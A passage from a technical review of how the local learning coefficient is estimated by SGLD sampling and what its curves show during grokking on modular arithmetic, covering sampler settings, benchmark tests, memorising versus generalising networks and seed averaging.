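| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 0.0000002 | 1 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 0.02 |
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 0.003 | 5 | 500 | 160 if β = 1/log n | 0.45 |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | 0.0001 | 5 | 700 | 30 | 0.24 |

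The last column, calculated from the other settings, gives the typical distance a weight would move by the end of the chain if it had no effect on the loss. This distance indicates how large a neighbourhood counts as "local". It is about 18 times as large in Lakkapragada's set-up as for ResNet18. In both of Lau and colleagues' experiments, the chain ends long before the pull has any real effect, since the pull alone would let such a weight drift by about 1. The chain length and step size kept those samples local, and γ hardly mattered.

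The two grokking set-ups also run opposite risks. If Lakkapragada used the 1/log n rule, a direction with curvature 1 settles within a few steps, but the chain diverges if any direction has a curvature above 8.3. With the settings given for Cullen and colleagues, a chain remains stable up to a curvature of about 1,300, but a direction with curvature 1 needs several times 570 steps to settle, and the whole chain has only 700. Unless the important directions have much higher curvature than 1, those chains were still spreading out while their losses were averaged, so the estimates are too low.

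We can't compare LLC estimates from different papers. Within one paper, using the same settings at every checkpoint makes the estimates more comparable, but their errors can still change during training as the basin's curvature and the gradient change.

### Tests against known values

There is no general proof that SGLD samples the right distribution for a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing convergence proofs assume the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. This assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, because the loss with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N and the gradient grows too fast once there are two or more layers. The evidence for the estimator therefore comes from tests where the true LLC is known.

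Deep linear networks are the main test because mathematicians have calculated their learning coefficients exactly. They compute only linear functions, but their weights are redundant, like those in the two-weight example w₁w₂x. Lau and colleagues tested 545 randomly generated networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range, and also when the researchers found the minimum by training instead of constructing it. However, the theoretical value was the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, so it is only a lower bound on the LLC of the particular solution tested.

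Lakkapragada tested LLC estimation on two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r. The theory gives an LLC of 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.429r². The estimates are about 12% too low across most of the range, but they rise with r as the theory predicts.

Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC for polynomials whose coefficients the network had to learn. Theory gives an LLC of half the number of coefficients, but the estimates came out lower. Lakkapragada's explanation is that limiting inputs to a short interval, such as −0.5 to 0.5, makes the model singular. I doubt this, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short. The estimator's pull toward the checkpoint seems a better explanation. On that interval x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient by 1 hardly alters the loss,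 and the estimator misses it as it misses any direction with very low curvature.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a more demanding benchmark. They generated deep linear networks at two kinds of perfect solution, the most degenerate ones and more typical ones, and calculated the exact LLC at each. They then compared plain SGLD with four other samplers, using 100 networks for each test, a million examples and 50,000 steps. On networks with about 10 million weights, SGLD's average error came near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its chains diverged. In a separate comparison on networks with up to about 10,000 weights, SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. If this bias carried over to grokking, SGLD would overstate the drop in the LLC when a network moved to a more degenerate solution.

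For an LLC curve, the order of the estimates matters more than their absolute size. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often two estimates were in the same order as the true values. On the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, kept the right order over a wider range of step sizes than the others. Both ordered networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate values. But the networks in this test varied widely in width and depth, so many pairs must have had very different LLCs. Two checkpoints of one network on either side of a suspected plateau may be much harder to tell apart.

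They recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easier to notice. When they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a small language model, too large a step size made RMSPropSGLD return numerical errors, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

None of these tests covers the middle of a grokking run. They start from exact or trained minima, mostly with 100,000 to a million examples, and linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy that other networks can have. The tests show that the estimator can work when it is well tuned, and that on average it gets large differences right.

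### What to ask of an LLC curve

Given all this, a curve of λ̂ over training should come with enough information to rule out the sampler as the source of its steps:

- Loss traces from several checkpoints, including some on each side of every jump. They should be flat after the burn-in at all of them, because settings that suit the end of training may fail in the middle.
- Several chains for each checkpoint, and a count of those that diverged or gave negative values. Lau and colleagues removed such cases by hand from their ResNet18 results and report that they were too rare to change the curves. If the failures cluster in one part of a run, removing them can change its shape.
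- The length of the gradient at each checkpoint. With nβ and γ, it gives a rough idea of how much of the estimate comes from sliding downhill.
- A sweep over step size, β and γ. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should leave λ̂ almost unchanged. Changing β or γ will usually move the whole curve up or down, but if a plateau reflects a real feature of the basin, it should begin and end at about the same checkpoints over a reasonable range of both.
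- Error bars that state what varies. The spread between chains at one checkpoint measures sampling error, and the spread between seeds mostly measures differences between training runs. Cullen and colleagues' bands show one standard deviation across 100 seeds, while Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 bars are 95% confidence intervals from five repeats, so the widths of the two aren't comparable.

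## Does it give the right values for memorising and generalising networks?

Panickssery and Vaintrob's hackathon project is the most direct test on modular addition, and its results are encouraging. Fully trained networks that had memorised had higher LLC estimates than those that generalised, and both sets of estimates grew with the modulus p roughly as theory predicts. It is less clear whether the estimates are the right size. Cullen and colleagues derived LLC formulas for a different network on the same task, and under those formulas the generalising solutions have the higher LLC.

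### Networks that can only memorise

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob used a network that looks up both numbers in the same embedding table, multiplies the two embeddings by separate matrices and adds the results. It then applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and computes a score for each of the p possible answers. They trained it for five prime values of p, the largest being 53, and averaged λ̂ over five training and sampling runs for each prime.

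The averages lay very close to a straight line in p, with a slope of about 8. In theory, the simplest network of this design has an effective dimension of 4p. Panickssery and Vaintrob leave the derivation to a later post, but we would expect roughly this number from a single circle, because placing each of the p numbers on the circle takes two coordinates and reading off each of the p answers takes two more.

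They describe this as agreement to within a factor of 2, but their conventions may add another factor of 2. They write the volume law as ε^(d/2) and call d the learning coefficient, whereas the usual λ is d/2, so an effective dimension of 4p corresponds to λ = 2p. If the plotted values come straight from Lau and colleagues' formula, they are four times the theoretical value.

The straight line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of weights in these networks grows linearly with p too, so an estimator that merely counted weights would also give a straight line. Two other comparisons make it unlikely that λ̂ is only counting weights. λ̂ rose only slightly with network size when Panickssery and Vaintrob varied the size by a factor of more than three, and it grew differently when they trained the same kind of network on a task it could only memorise.

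For this second comparison they used a random commutative operation, a table of random answers whose only rule is that (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer. They trained networks on 80% of the table, for table sizes p in multiples of 5 up to 40. λ̂ grew roughly with the square of p, and up to p = 25 it matched the number of training pairs, 0.8p², plus a constant.

| p | Generalising, about 8p | Memorising, about 0.8p² (without the constant) |
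|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 200 | 500 |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 (extrapolated) |

At p = 25, the memorising network is about two and a half times as complex as the generalising one. If the constant were zero, the generalising network would be more complex below p = 10, which makes sense because storing a very small table may be simpler than building a circle.

The quadratic growth is more convincing than the factor of 0.8. The match with 0.8p² is based on only five table sizes and a constant chosen to fit them. No theorem shows that memorising one example adds exactly one unit to λ. With p possible answers, one example could restrict as many as p − 1 directions in the output, or far fewer if the loss is already close to zero.

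Beyond p = 25 the quadratic fit got worse. The number of weights needed to memorise a table grows at least in proportion to p², but the number in this design grows only in proportion to p. The larger networks therefore had trouble reaching zero loss, and Panickssery and Vaintrob expect that wider networks would follow the quadratic to larger p. The memorising networks still had clearly higher learning coefficient estimates than the generalising ones across the larger tables they tried.

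This is good evidence that the estimator can distinguish a memorised table from a learned rule when the architecture is the same. It doesn't show what value to expect midway through a grokking run, because every network in the comparison had finished training and the memorisers had learned a different task. A network that has memorised part of an addition table may already use some of the table's structure, as He and colleagues' perturbed Fourier solution does.

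Panickssery and Vaintrob point out another mismatch with the theory, besides the limited number of examples. The number of possible answers grows with p, whereas Watanabe's results assume that it is small compared with the number of examples.

### Four circuits or seven

In Panickssery and Vaintrob's runs modulo 53, the number of circles varied from four to seven, but the values of λ̂ were within about 10% of each other. If each circle added about the same amount to λ̂, a network with seven circles should have had nearly twice the value of a network with four.

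They suggest that this is because the circuits are redundant. If one circuit is enough to keep the loss low, a perturbation can damage all the others as long as it leaves that one intact. The loss (w₁w₂)² behaves like this, and its λ is 1/2 whether one weight is zero or both are. By the same reasoning, a network with many circuits has the λ of a single circuit.

This doesn't fit well with their explanation for the slope of 8. They propose that the slope is twice the theoretical 4 because their networks need at least two circuits to reach a low loss. We can test the combination with three weights and the loss

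w₁²w₂² + w₁²w₃² + w₂²w₃²

which is zero whenever at least two of the three weights are zero. Where exactly two are zero, λ = 1. At the origin, where all three are zero, the volume law gives λ = 3/4. The number of spare circuits now matters, although not very much. Extending the calculation to larger numbers, λ falls by 12.5% between four circuits and seven, which is too close to the reported spread of about 10% for the data to decide. But needing two circuits would then raise the slope only from 4 to about 5, so the slope of 8 still needs another explanation.

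Panickssery and Vaintrob also caution that a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than this picture of interchangeable parts implies. They expect λ̂ to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of regularisation. If regularisation is strong and the circuits are small, λ̂ should grow with the number of circuits. If regularisation is weak and the circuits are large, the estimate should become degenerate.

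Within that range, if a network completes its circles one after another, λ̂ should show hardly any steps after the first one or two circles, which makes that false alarm less likely.

### Formulas for a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues chose a network simple enough for a calculation. It has one hidden layer of K neurons, no biases, and a square activation function. A neuron with weight s_a for the first number and t_b for the second has activation (s_a + t_b)², and p further weights connect the neuron to the p outputs. The loss is the squared error, after subtracting the average over examples.

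A neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, 3p in total. Doubling its incoming weights multiplies the activation by four, and dividing the outgoing weights by four cancels this out. One direction therefore has no effect on the output, which leaves 3p − 1. If the directions of different neurons don't overlap and the loss curves upward along all of them, the network has K(3p − 1) effective parameters and

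λ_gen = K(3p − 1)/2

This value is for a "generic" generalising solution, in which no special relation between neurons makes any directions redundant.

For memorisation, Cullen and colleagues use an idealised early stage of training, in which the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and the network learns only the outgoing ones. The output is then linear in the weights that can change. For each of the p outputs, the number of effective parameters is the number of linearly independent activation patterns across the K neurons. They show that

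p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ_mem ≤ pK/2

for widths well below p² but above 2p − 1.

Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. The paper doesn't give the values of the formulas at this size, but they are easy to work out:

| Quantity | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
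| Half the number of weights | 3pK/2 | 81,408 |

We can narrow the memorising range further. The activation (s_a + t_b)² contains the product s_a t_b, which can vary separately for every pair (a, b), so random neurons can produce patterns in all p² = 2,809 dimensions. The patterns of only 1,024 such neurons are almost certain to be linearly independent, so λ_mem is at the upper bound of 27,136.

That makes the generalising solution about three times as complex as the memorising one, whereas the paper describes grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one. The mismatch occurs at every width K, since K(3p − 1)/2 always exceeds pK/2.

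### Why the order comes out reversed

The most obvious problem is that the two formulas describe different models. The memorising formula freezes the incoming weights, which excludes two thirds of the network's parameters, while the generalising formula counts all of them. In the full network the incoming weights can also vary, so the LLC of a memorising solution could be much higher than 27,136.

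The frozen network isn't quite a memoriser at this width either, because its 1,024 activation patterns can't in general fit the 1,124 training pairs exactly. It may still classify every training pair correctly, since that only requires the correct output to be the largest. But comparing LLCs assumes that both solutions have almost the same training loss.

Cullen and colleagues also consider that the trained network may effectively use fewer neurons than it has. In that case, they replace K in the generalising formula with an effective width K_eff, the number of distinct neurons that contribute to the output. The generalising value falls below 27,136 only if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the network's 1,024 neurons. It falls below the lower bound of 2,783 only if K_eff is at most 35.

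A network with an effective width of 35 cannot fit the whole table with zero squared error. Each neuron supplies only one product s_a t_b, which has rank 1. The table of correct values for a single answer c has a 1 wherever a + b = c and a 0 elsewhere. After removing everything that depends on a alone or b alone, this table still has rank p − 1 = 52, so the network needs at least 52 neurons. Getting every answer right is much easier than reaching zero squared error. Google's PAIR research team found that five ReLU neurons are enough for perfect accuracy modulo 67 if the numbers are already arranged on a circle.

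Under the formula, an effective width between 52 and 343 would restore the expected order. Weight decay could plausibly shrink the remaining neurons' weights to zero, but these idle neurons would still add to the LLC, just as the two-weight network w₁w₂x has λ = 1/2 when it always outputs zero. Near zero, an idle quadratic neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v raises the loss by about |v|²|w|⁴. By the volume law, it adds about p/2 ≈ 26.5 to λ, compared with 79 for an active neuron.

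Adding these contributions gives a λ of about 29,900 for a network with 52 active and 972 idle neurons. Even with no active neurons, the total would be about 27,100, the same as the memorising value. This sum is only a rough guide, since idle neurons could cancel each other's effects. The smaller effective width gives the lower LLC for a network with its idle neurons removed, but probably not for the original network, which is the one the sampler perturbs.

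### A ceiling on the number of directions

The formula's value for the generalising network, 80,896, is also too high under the smoothness conditions of Cullen and colleagues' theorem. Under those conditions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the network's outputs. The full table has p² inputs and the network gives p outputs for each, so there are p³ = 148,877 outputs and at most that many independent directions. λ therefore can't exceed about 74,400.

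The discrepancy comes from one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes the network by p symmetric matrices, one for each output, and assumes that any small change to these matrices affects the loss. This would be reasonable if the inputs could be arbitrary vectors. But in modular addition, each input contains exactly one first number and one second number, so the matrix entries that link two different first numbers are never used. Changing those entries doesn't affect the loss, but the formula wrongly counts them.

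The same restriction removes a direction from every neuron, because adding a constant to all of its s_a and subtracting the same constant from all of its t_b doesn't change any activation. The count per neuron should therefore be 3p − 2 instead of 3p − 1, which makes little numerical difference. The ceiling matters more, and the network reaches it at a width of about 950.

The upper bound is even lower for the quantity that researchers estimate, because λ̂ uses the training loss. With 1,124 training pairs and 53 outputs, the network has 59,572 values to fit, so λ is at most about 29,800 for any memorising or generalising solution that fits them exactly and satisfies the same smoothness conditions. A generic solution of either kind would probably be close to this limit, since the network has almost three times as many weights as values to fit.

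Counting parameters therefore doesn't explain why the LLC falls when this network groks. The fall must come from something the generic formulas leave out, such as neurons with matching frequencies or weights that have become redundant. Both are plausible in a network that has learned a Fourier circuit, but Cullen and colleagues haven't calculated the LLC of such a solution.

### What the scaling tests show

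Cullen and colleagues tested their formula for generalising networks, K(3p − 1)/2, by training networks with several values of p and width K and estimating the LLC at the end. Networks of every width generalised, and their estimates grew linearly with p at each K and with K at each p, as the formula predicts. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network isn't just a small solution with redundant neurons added, because its LLC would then equal the small network's.

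But many other quantities grow in the same way. The network has 3pK weights, so half the number of weights would pass this test, as would the memorising upper bound pK/2. A small solution plus idle neurons would also pass the test for K, if each idle neuron adds about p/2. The test confirms that λ̂ changes regularly with the size of the network, but it doesn't distinguish the generalising formula from these alternatives.

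The ceiling on the training set allows a sharper test of the estimates at large widths. At p = 53 with 40% of the pairs, the number of independent directions in an exact solution reaches its maximum at a width K of about 380, so λ should stop growing with K beyond that point. If the estimates keep rising linearly well past this width, the extra growth must come from the sampler or from networks that don't fit their data exactly.

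The results for width also differ from those of Panickssery and Vaintrob, whose larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The two projects used different activation functions and sampler settings, any of which could explain the difference. So far, λ̂ has been found to be proportional to width only in quadratic networks under one set of sampler settings.

### Sizes and order

None of these experiments checks the absolute size of λ̂ in a quadratic network. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the localisation strength and the sampler's step size, the estimate for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore keep the settings fixed and treat the values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale.

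Better settings might not be enough to give the right values. At the paper's setting of nβ = 30, a λ of 27,136 would mean an average excess loss of about 905 over the samples, whereas a network that outputs zero for every input has a squared error of at most 1 per example. Even at β = 1, the average would be about 24, far outside the range where the volume law holds.

The ranking of two LLC estimates is more useful than their values, provided the networks share an architecture. Lakkapragada mentions a counterexample for networks with different architectures in a footnote, but gives no data. When fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a generalising linear model built from sines and cosines. The wide network had so many redundant weights that its solution counted as simpler.

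Lakkapragada also measured the LLC before and after grokking within single runs. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay before grokking from the change in free energy, and the fitted line had the expected slope but explained little of the variation. The paper defines this change as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, and states that it is negative. Taken literally, this means that free energy rises and the network moves to a solution that Bayesian learning favours less, but the accompanying text describes a decrease. The sign is probably a mistake, but it makes these runs hard to use as evidence for the order of the LLC values.

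Panickssery and Vaintrob's comparison of a random table with an addition table remains the best evidence that memorising networks have a higher λ̂ than generalising ones. It allows us to read a higher λ̂ as a sign of memorisation when the architecture, amount of data and sampler settings are the same and the network is close to a minimum. It also supports comparisons of how λ̂ grows with p. It doesn't give absolute values for memorising, generalising or intermediate plateaus, so a plateau's height can only be judged against other checkpoints from the same set-up.

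## What does the curve look like over a grokking run?

In published runs on a single task, the LLC estimate rises to a peak, falls as the network generalises and then settles. None of these curves shows an intermediate plateau that recurs across runs. The lack of such a plateau fits the two-solution hypothesis, but the most thorough curve is an average over 100 networks, and averaging can hide steps that every network took.

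### The curve for a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues trained their quadratic network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. They used a learning rate (the optimiser's step size) of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.00001 and batches of 128 examples. Each run lasted 100,000 epochs with a checkpoint every 100 epochs, which gives about 1,000 LLC estimates per run. They plotted the average over 100 seeds.

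Training loss collapses almost at once, and training accuracy reaches its ceiling soon after. Validation accuracy, the accuracy on held-out pairs, stays poor for a long time. The LLC estimate climbs to a peak during this wait and then falls while validation accuracy rises sharply. Over the whole run it closely follows the validation loss, even though the sampler uses only training examples. (The Hessian trace also peaks before the network generalises and then falls, but it rises again near the end.)

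If a network stays in one memorising basin for thousands of epochs, its LLC should be nearly constant during that time, so the two-solution hypothesis allows for a plateau. The curve averaged over runs has a peak instead. Either the memorising solution keeps changing until the network generalises, or individual runs do plateau but at different times, so averaging hides the plateaus.

The late fall, after both accuracies have levelled off, ends in a final plateau. Cullen and colleagues attribute the fall to continued optimisation under weight decay. Whether weight decay can have this effect here depends on the optimiser. With plain SGD or AdamW, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, which is one part in a billion at these settings. Over a run of about 900,000 steps, the total shrinkage is roughly 0.1%, too little to prune anything. Adam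 enlarges small gradients, so the same weight decay can have a much larger effect if it is added to the loss as a penalty.

Cullen and colleagues then varied p, the width, the weight decay and the learning rate, starting from a baseline with a single fixed seed. The LLC estimate again tracked generalisation in each case. They present these repeats as evidence of statistical significance, but changing the settings instead tests whether the shape of the curve depends on those settings. If each curve is a single run, as the baseline suggests, the curves are also useful because no averaging has smoothed them. Cullen and colleagues report no intermediate plateau in any of them.

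### Does the rise only reflect falling training loss?

Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC during training in their 2023 hackathon project. They adjusted the sampler's temperature and kept the samples orthogonal to the gradient. They reported that the estimate followed the test loss and reflected the change from memorising to generalising. At fixed settings the curves looked similar from run to run, but they were more sensitive to those settings than the estimates for trained networks. Their networks generalised early in training, so the delay before generalisation was shorter than in a typical grokking run.

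A commenter on the project couldn't find a point on the LLC curve that marked the start of generalisation. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The LLC estimate began to rise more steeply around the time of that fall, but the commenter thought the falling training loss could explain this.

This could happen because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average sampled loss, so λ̂ rises whenever the first falls and the second stays the same. Suppose the sampler's noise is strong enough to destroy everything the network has learned. With 53 possible answers the sampled loss is then about 3.97, the loss from guessing, at every checkpoint. For nβ = 160 this gives

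λ̂ = 160 × (3.97 − L(w*))

The estimate is 0 for an untrained network, 315 when the training loss has fallen to 2, and 635 when the loss reaches zero. The curve is the training loss inverted and contains no information about the basin.

This objection applies to the rise but not to the fall. Once the training loss stays close to zero, λ̂ can drop only if the sampled loss drops, which means that the same sampling procedure now raises the loss by less. So the fall is better evidence of a change in the basin than the rise is. In Cullen and colleagues' runs, part of the rise also comes after training accuracy has reached its maximum. The objection can explain only a limited amount of this later rise, because the training loss has little left to fall. At their nβ of 30, a decrease in training loss from 0.05 to zero adds only 1.5 to λ̂ if the sampled loss doesn't change.

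Two other curves on modular addition have a similar shape. Cullen and colleagues used DevInterp, LLC software by Stan van Wingerden and colleagues, which includes a grokking example based on Panickssery and Vaintrob's project. In that example, the LLC estimate also closely tracks the test loss, even though it is computed from only the training data.

The other curve comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), which compares the LLC estimate with a count of the features used by a small network trained on addition modulo 53. To get this count, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activations down into features of which only a few are active at a time. They then calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ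 pᵢ log pᵢ). For ten features, the count is ten if their shares are equal and little more than one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activation.

The LLC estimate rose at first and then fell smoothly, while the feature count dropped sharply around epoch 60, when the network generalised. This difference in shape is more informative for our question than the strong correlation between the two measures (r = 0.908) that Bereska and colleagues emphasise, because two curves that both end well below an early high point will usually correlate strongly. If the feature count is right, a network can reorganise its internal representation abruptly while its LLC estimate declines without a visible step.

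### Stages in a transformer

The curves described so far come from small networks without attention. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) estimated the LLC during a transformer's grokking run. The network had four layers, each with eight attention heads (components that control how much each position in the input draws on the others). It trained for 20,000 epochs on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1.

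Verma estimated the LLC at 11 checkpoints, mainly to compare it with a less compute-intensive measure of how differently the heads spread their attention. The correlation between the two was 0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.82), so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

Verma identified this run's five stages from the attention patterns, not from the LLC. The heads become more alike around the time of grokking, then diverge, become alike again, and diverge a second time. In the last stage their patterns become almost identical and test accuracy falls to 46%.

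Most of this happens after the network has generalised, so these stages can't be intermediate solutions on the way to generalisation. They also don't recur reliably. The full pattern was pronounced in only about a third of the seeds at this weight decay, and in a separate test three of five seeds still generalised at epoch 20,000. Verma leaves open which algorithm the heads carry out at each stage.

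The 11 LLC estimates would probably have missed an intermediate plateau, because their checkpoints are spread from epoch 100 to epoch 20,000 and Verma places the onset of grokking within the first 500 epochs.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also applies singular learning theory to grokking, and concludes that the generalising solution has a far lower learning coefficient than the memorising one. It uses a proxy based on the number of active parameters instead of estimating the LLC by sampling, and acknowledges that the true coefficient can be much smaller than this proxy. Its model has a memorising state and a generalising state, with a sharp crossover between them that depends partly on an explicit penalty for using many parameters. Because the model has only these two states, it can't be used to test whether real networks pass through a third.

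Published LLC curves for grokking come almost entirely from modular addition. Permutation composition would be a better task for finding steps in the curve, because Chughtai and colleagues found that their network learned a permutation's sign long before the rest of the rule. Apparently no one has published an LLC curve for that task.

### Learning rate and the height of the peak

Cullen and colleagues also asked whether the height of the peak has anything to do with how severe the grokking is. They define a grokking severity measure (GSM) for a run of T epochs:

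GSM = (1/T) Σ |a_train(x) − a_val(x)|, summed over epochs x = 1 to T

Here a_train and a_val are the training and validation accuracies. If the final validation accuracy is below 95%, the GSM is set to zero.

Suppose a network fits its training pairs almost immediately, stays at 2% validation accuracy until epoch 30,000 and then jumps to 100%. Over 100,000 epochs its GSM is 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.29. If the jump comes at epoch 3,000, the GSM is about 0.03. A network that never generalises and one that generalises without delay both score zero, so we need to look at the accuracies to tell them apart.

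Cullen and colleagues found that the GSM fell markedly as the learning rate increased, with similar trends at several weight decays. They also found lower LLC peaks at higher learning rates. They suggest that larger steps steer the optimiser away from sharper regions with a high LLC, so the network spends less time memorising. They describe this as an interpretation and don't derive it from the theory.

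A simpler explanation for the milder grokking is that a network taking steps ten times as large along the same path needs a tenth of the epochs, which by itself would lower the GSM from 0.29 to 0.03. We could remove this effect by multiplying the delay in epochs by the learning rate.

The lower peaks might be due to the estimator, since speed alone doesn't explain them. Larger steps make the weights fluctuate at a slightly higher training loss, which can lower the estimate even if the basin is the same.

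A better test of the link between peak height and severity would keep the learning rate fixed. We could do this with Cullen and colleagues' 100 seeds by checking whether those with the highest peaks also took longest to generalise.

### Comparing only the two ends of the run

Lakkapragada used more runs but took only two LLC estimates from each of the 168 that grokked, then plotted the distribution of the changes. The first estimate came when the network had only memorised, and the second after it had generalised. Two estimates can show whether the LLC fell, but not whether it fell gradually, in one step or in several. A fall isn't guaranteed, since the memorising network had the lower LLC in Lakkapragada's sine-wave example.

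The purpose of the experiment was to explain the length of the delay. Lakkapragada borrowed an idea from chemistry, Svante Arrhenius's law for the speed of reactions, and proposed that

j − i ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF), with ΔF = F_i − F_j

- i and j are the training steps at which the network has memorised and generalised.
- F_i and F_j are its free energies at those steps.
- β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as learning rate and batch size.

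The interpretation of this result depends on the sign convention for ΔF, which is unclear. If β_eff is positive, the formula predicts that the logarithm of the delay rises with ΔF. Lakkapragada found a downward slope and called it consistent with the hypothesis. This makes sense if the plot shows free energy after grokking minus free energy before. ΔF is then negative, as the paper reports, and the downward slope means that networks with a larger drop in free energy took longer to grok, which matches the hypothesis as worded in the paper. If the plot follows the printed definition, the slope means the opposite and counts against the hypothesis.

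Even with the sign settled, the formula uses the wrong free-energy difference for a rate law. In Arrhenius's law, the waiting time depends on the barrier, which is the rise from the starting state to the highest point on the path, and not on the overall drop from start to end. Suppose two networks both go from a free energy of 100 to 60, but one path peaks at 105 and the other at 110. Both drops are 40, but the barriers are 5 and 10. With β_eff = 1, the second network would take e⁵, or about 148, times as long to make the transition. In families of similar chemical reactions, a larger drop in energy often goes with a lower barrier and a faster reaction, the reverse of what Lakkapragada proposes. The paper leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

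A missing barrier could explain the weak fit, but there are other possible reasons. Errors in the LLC estimates add scatter to ΔF, which makes any real relationship look weaker. The analysis also leaves out the networks that hadn't grokked by the end of training, some of which may have had the longest delays.

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, very small networks that go through several sudden changes in one run. The slope was upward, but it turned downward with a cruder method of detecting the changes in the loss curve. Lakkapragada rightly calls this experiment inconclusive.

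### What an average over seeds can hide

Suppose two runs go through the same three stages, with LLC estimates of 100, 60 and 20, and each stays at 60 for 20,000 epochs. The only difference is that run B is 30,000 epochs behind run A.

| Epochs | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000–40,000 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| 40,000–50,000 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 50,000–70,000 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
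| 70,000–100,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each run falls in two steps of 40, but the average falls in four steps of 20. The average spends 40,000 epochs at 80 and 40, values neither network ever has. It also spends 10,000 epochs at 60, which looks like the real intermediate stage only by coincidence, because run A has already finished falling and run B hasn't started.

With 100 runs, one run's drop of 40 lowers the average by only 0.4. If the runs drop at widely different times, the average falls in 200 tiny steps and looks like a smooth slope. The average is sure to show a plateau at its true height only if all the runs are on it at the same time. In the example they never are, because the runs are 30,000 epochs apart and the plateau lasts only 20,000.

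The standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. In this example it is 40 between epochs 40,000 and 50,000, so a wide band would show that the runs are out of step. But two runs that each fall straight from 100 to 20 would produce the same band after one has fallen and before the other does.

Looking at a single run avoids the blurring, but then we can't tell whether its steps recur. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, criticises the common practice of reporting grokking from single runs and instead measures how often it occurs across many seeds. *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?*, a forum post, reports on 20 toy models of superposition trained with identical settings but different seeds. Only about a quarter of them showed a plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of their weights (roughly, the number of independent directions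 they use). In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points of the same run. But at another setting, where no such jump occurs, the estimate drifted about three times as much. This is informal work on a different task, so it is weak evidence about how often stages occur in grokking, but it shows why both the individual runs and their number matter.

One remedy is to align the runs before averaging, for example at the epoch where each run's validation accuracy passes 50%. If we move run B back by 30,000 epochs, it coincides with run A and the plateau at 60 reappears in the average. This works only if the plateau is about the same number of epochs from the chosen event in every run.

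Another remedy is to ignore timing, pool the LLC estimates from all checkpoints of all runs, and count how often each value occurs. In the example, 20% of the estimates are at 60, the real stage, and none are at 80 or 40, the false ones. In practice, sampling noise and differences between seeds would spread each stage over a range of values. Many estimates near one value could also mean that the LLC falls more slowly there in every run, so we would still have to find out what the networks compute at those checkpoints.

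This check is fairly easy because Cullen and colleagues' public repository stores the LLC values for each run. Until someone does it, their average curve is weak evidence against intermediate plateaus. The single-seed repeats are better evidence on this point, but there are few of them at any one setting.

It would also help to know in advance what stages a run should have. *Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking* tries to set up such a run by training one transformer on both modular addition and modular multiplication.

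## If a network must learn two operations, does the curve show two stages?

In the multi-problem grokking experiment, a transformer generalised on addition and multiplication at different times, but its LLC estimate rose once and fell once, showing only one stage. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to find hidden stages with the LLC, because the network is known to pass through a state where it has generalised on one operation but not the other. The result counts less against the method if that state was too brief to show up in the estimate, as it probably was in some of the runs.

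### One transformer, two operations

The experiment was a capstone project for an online AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact. Its author trained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 113 together. Each input had a marker between the two numbers, 1 for addition and 0 for multiplication. For example, 5, 1, 13 means 5 + 13, which is 18, and 8, 0, 23 means 8 × 23, which is 71 modulo 113. The training set always had 16,900 problems, and between 30% and 70% of them were addition.

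Addition and multiplication have separate test losses. Between the drop in one loss and the drop in the other, the network has a rule for one operation and still relies on memory for the other. This state combines a generalising solution for some inputs with a memorising solution for the rest, so it isn't an intermediate solution as defined earlier. It is still a good test of the method, because we know what the state is and when it begins and ends. If the LLC curve can't show it, the curve is unlikely to show subtler states that nobody knows about in advance.

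The author expected the different speeds of grokking to create separate stages in the LLC curve. The two test losses did fall separately, at times that depended on the mix. But the LLC estimate rose quickly as the network overfitted, then declined only once as it generalised, and the curve had much the same shape at every mix. The author concluded that the data didn't support the hypothesis.

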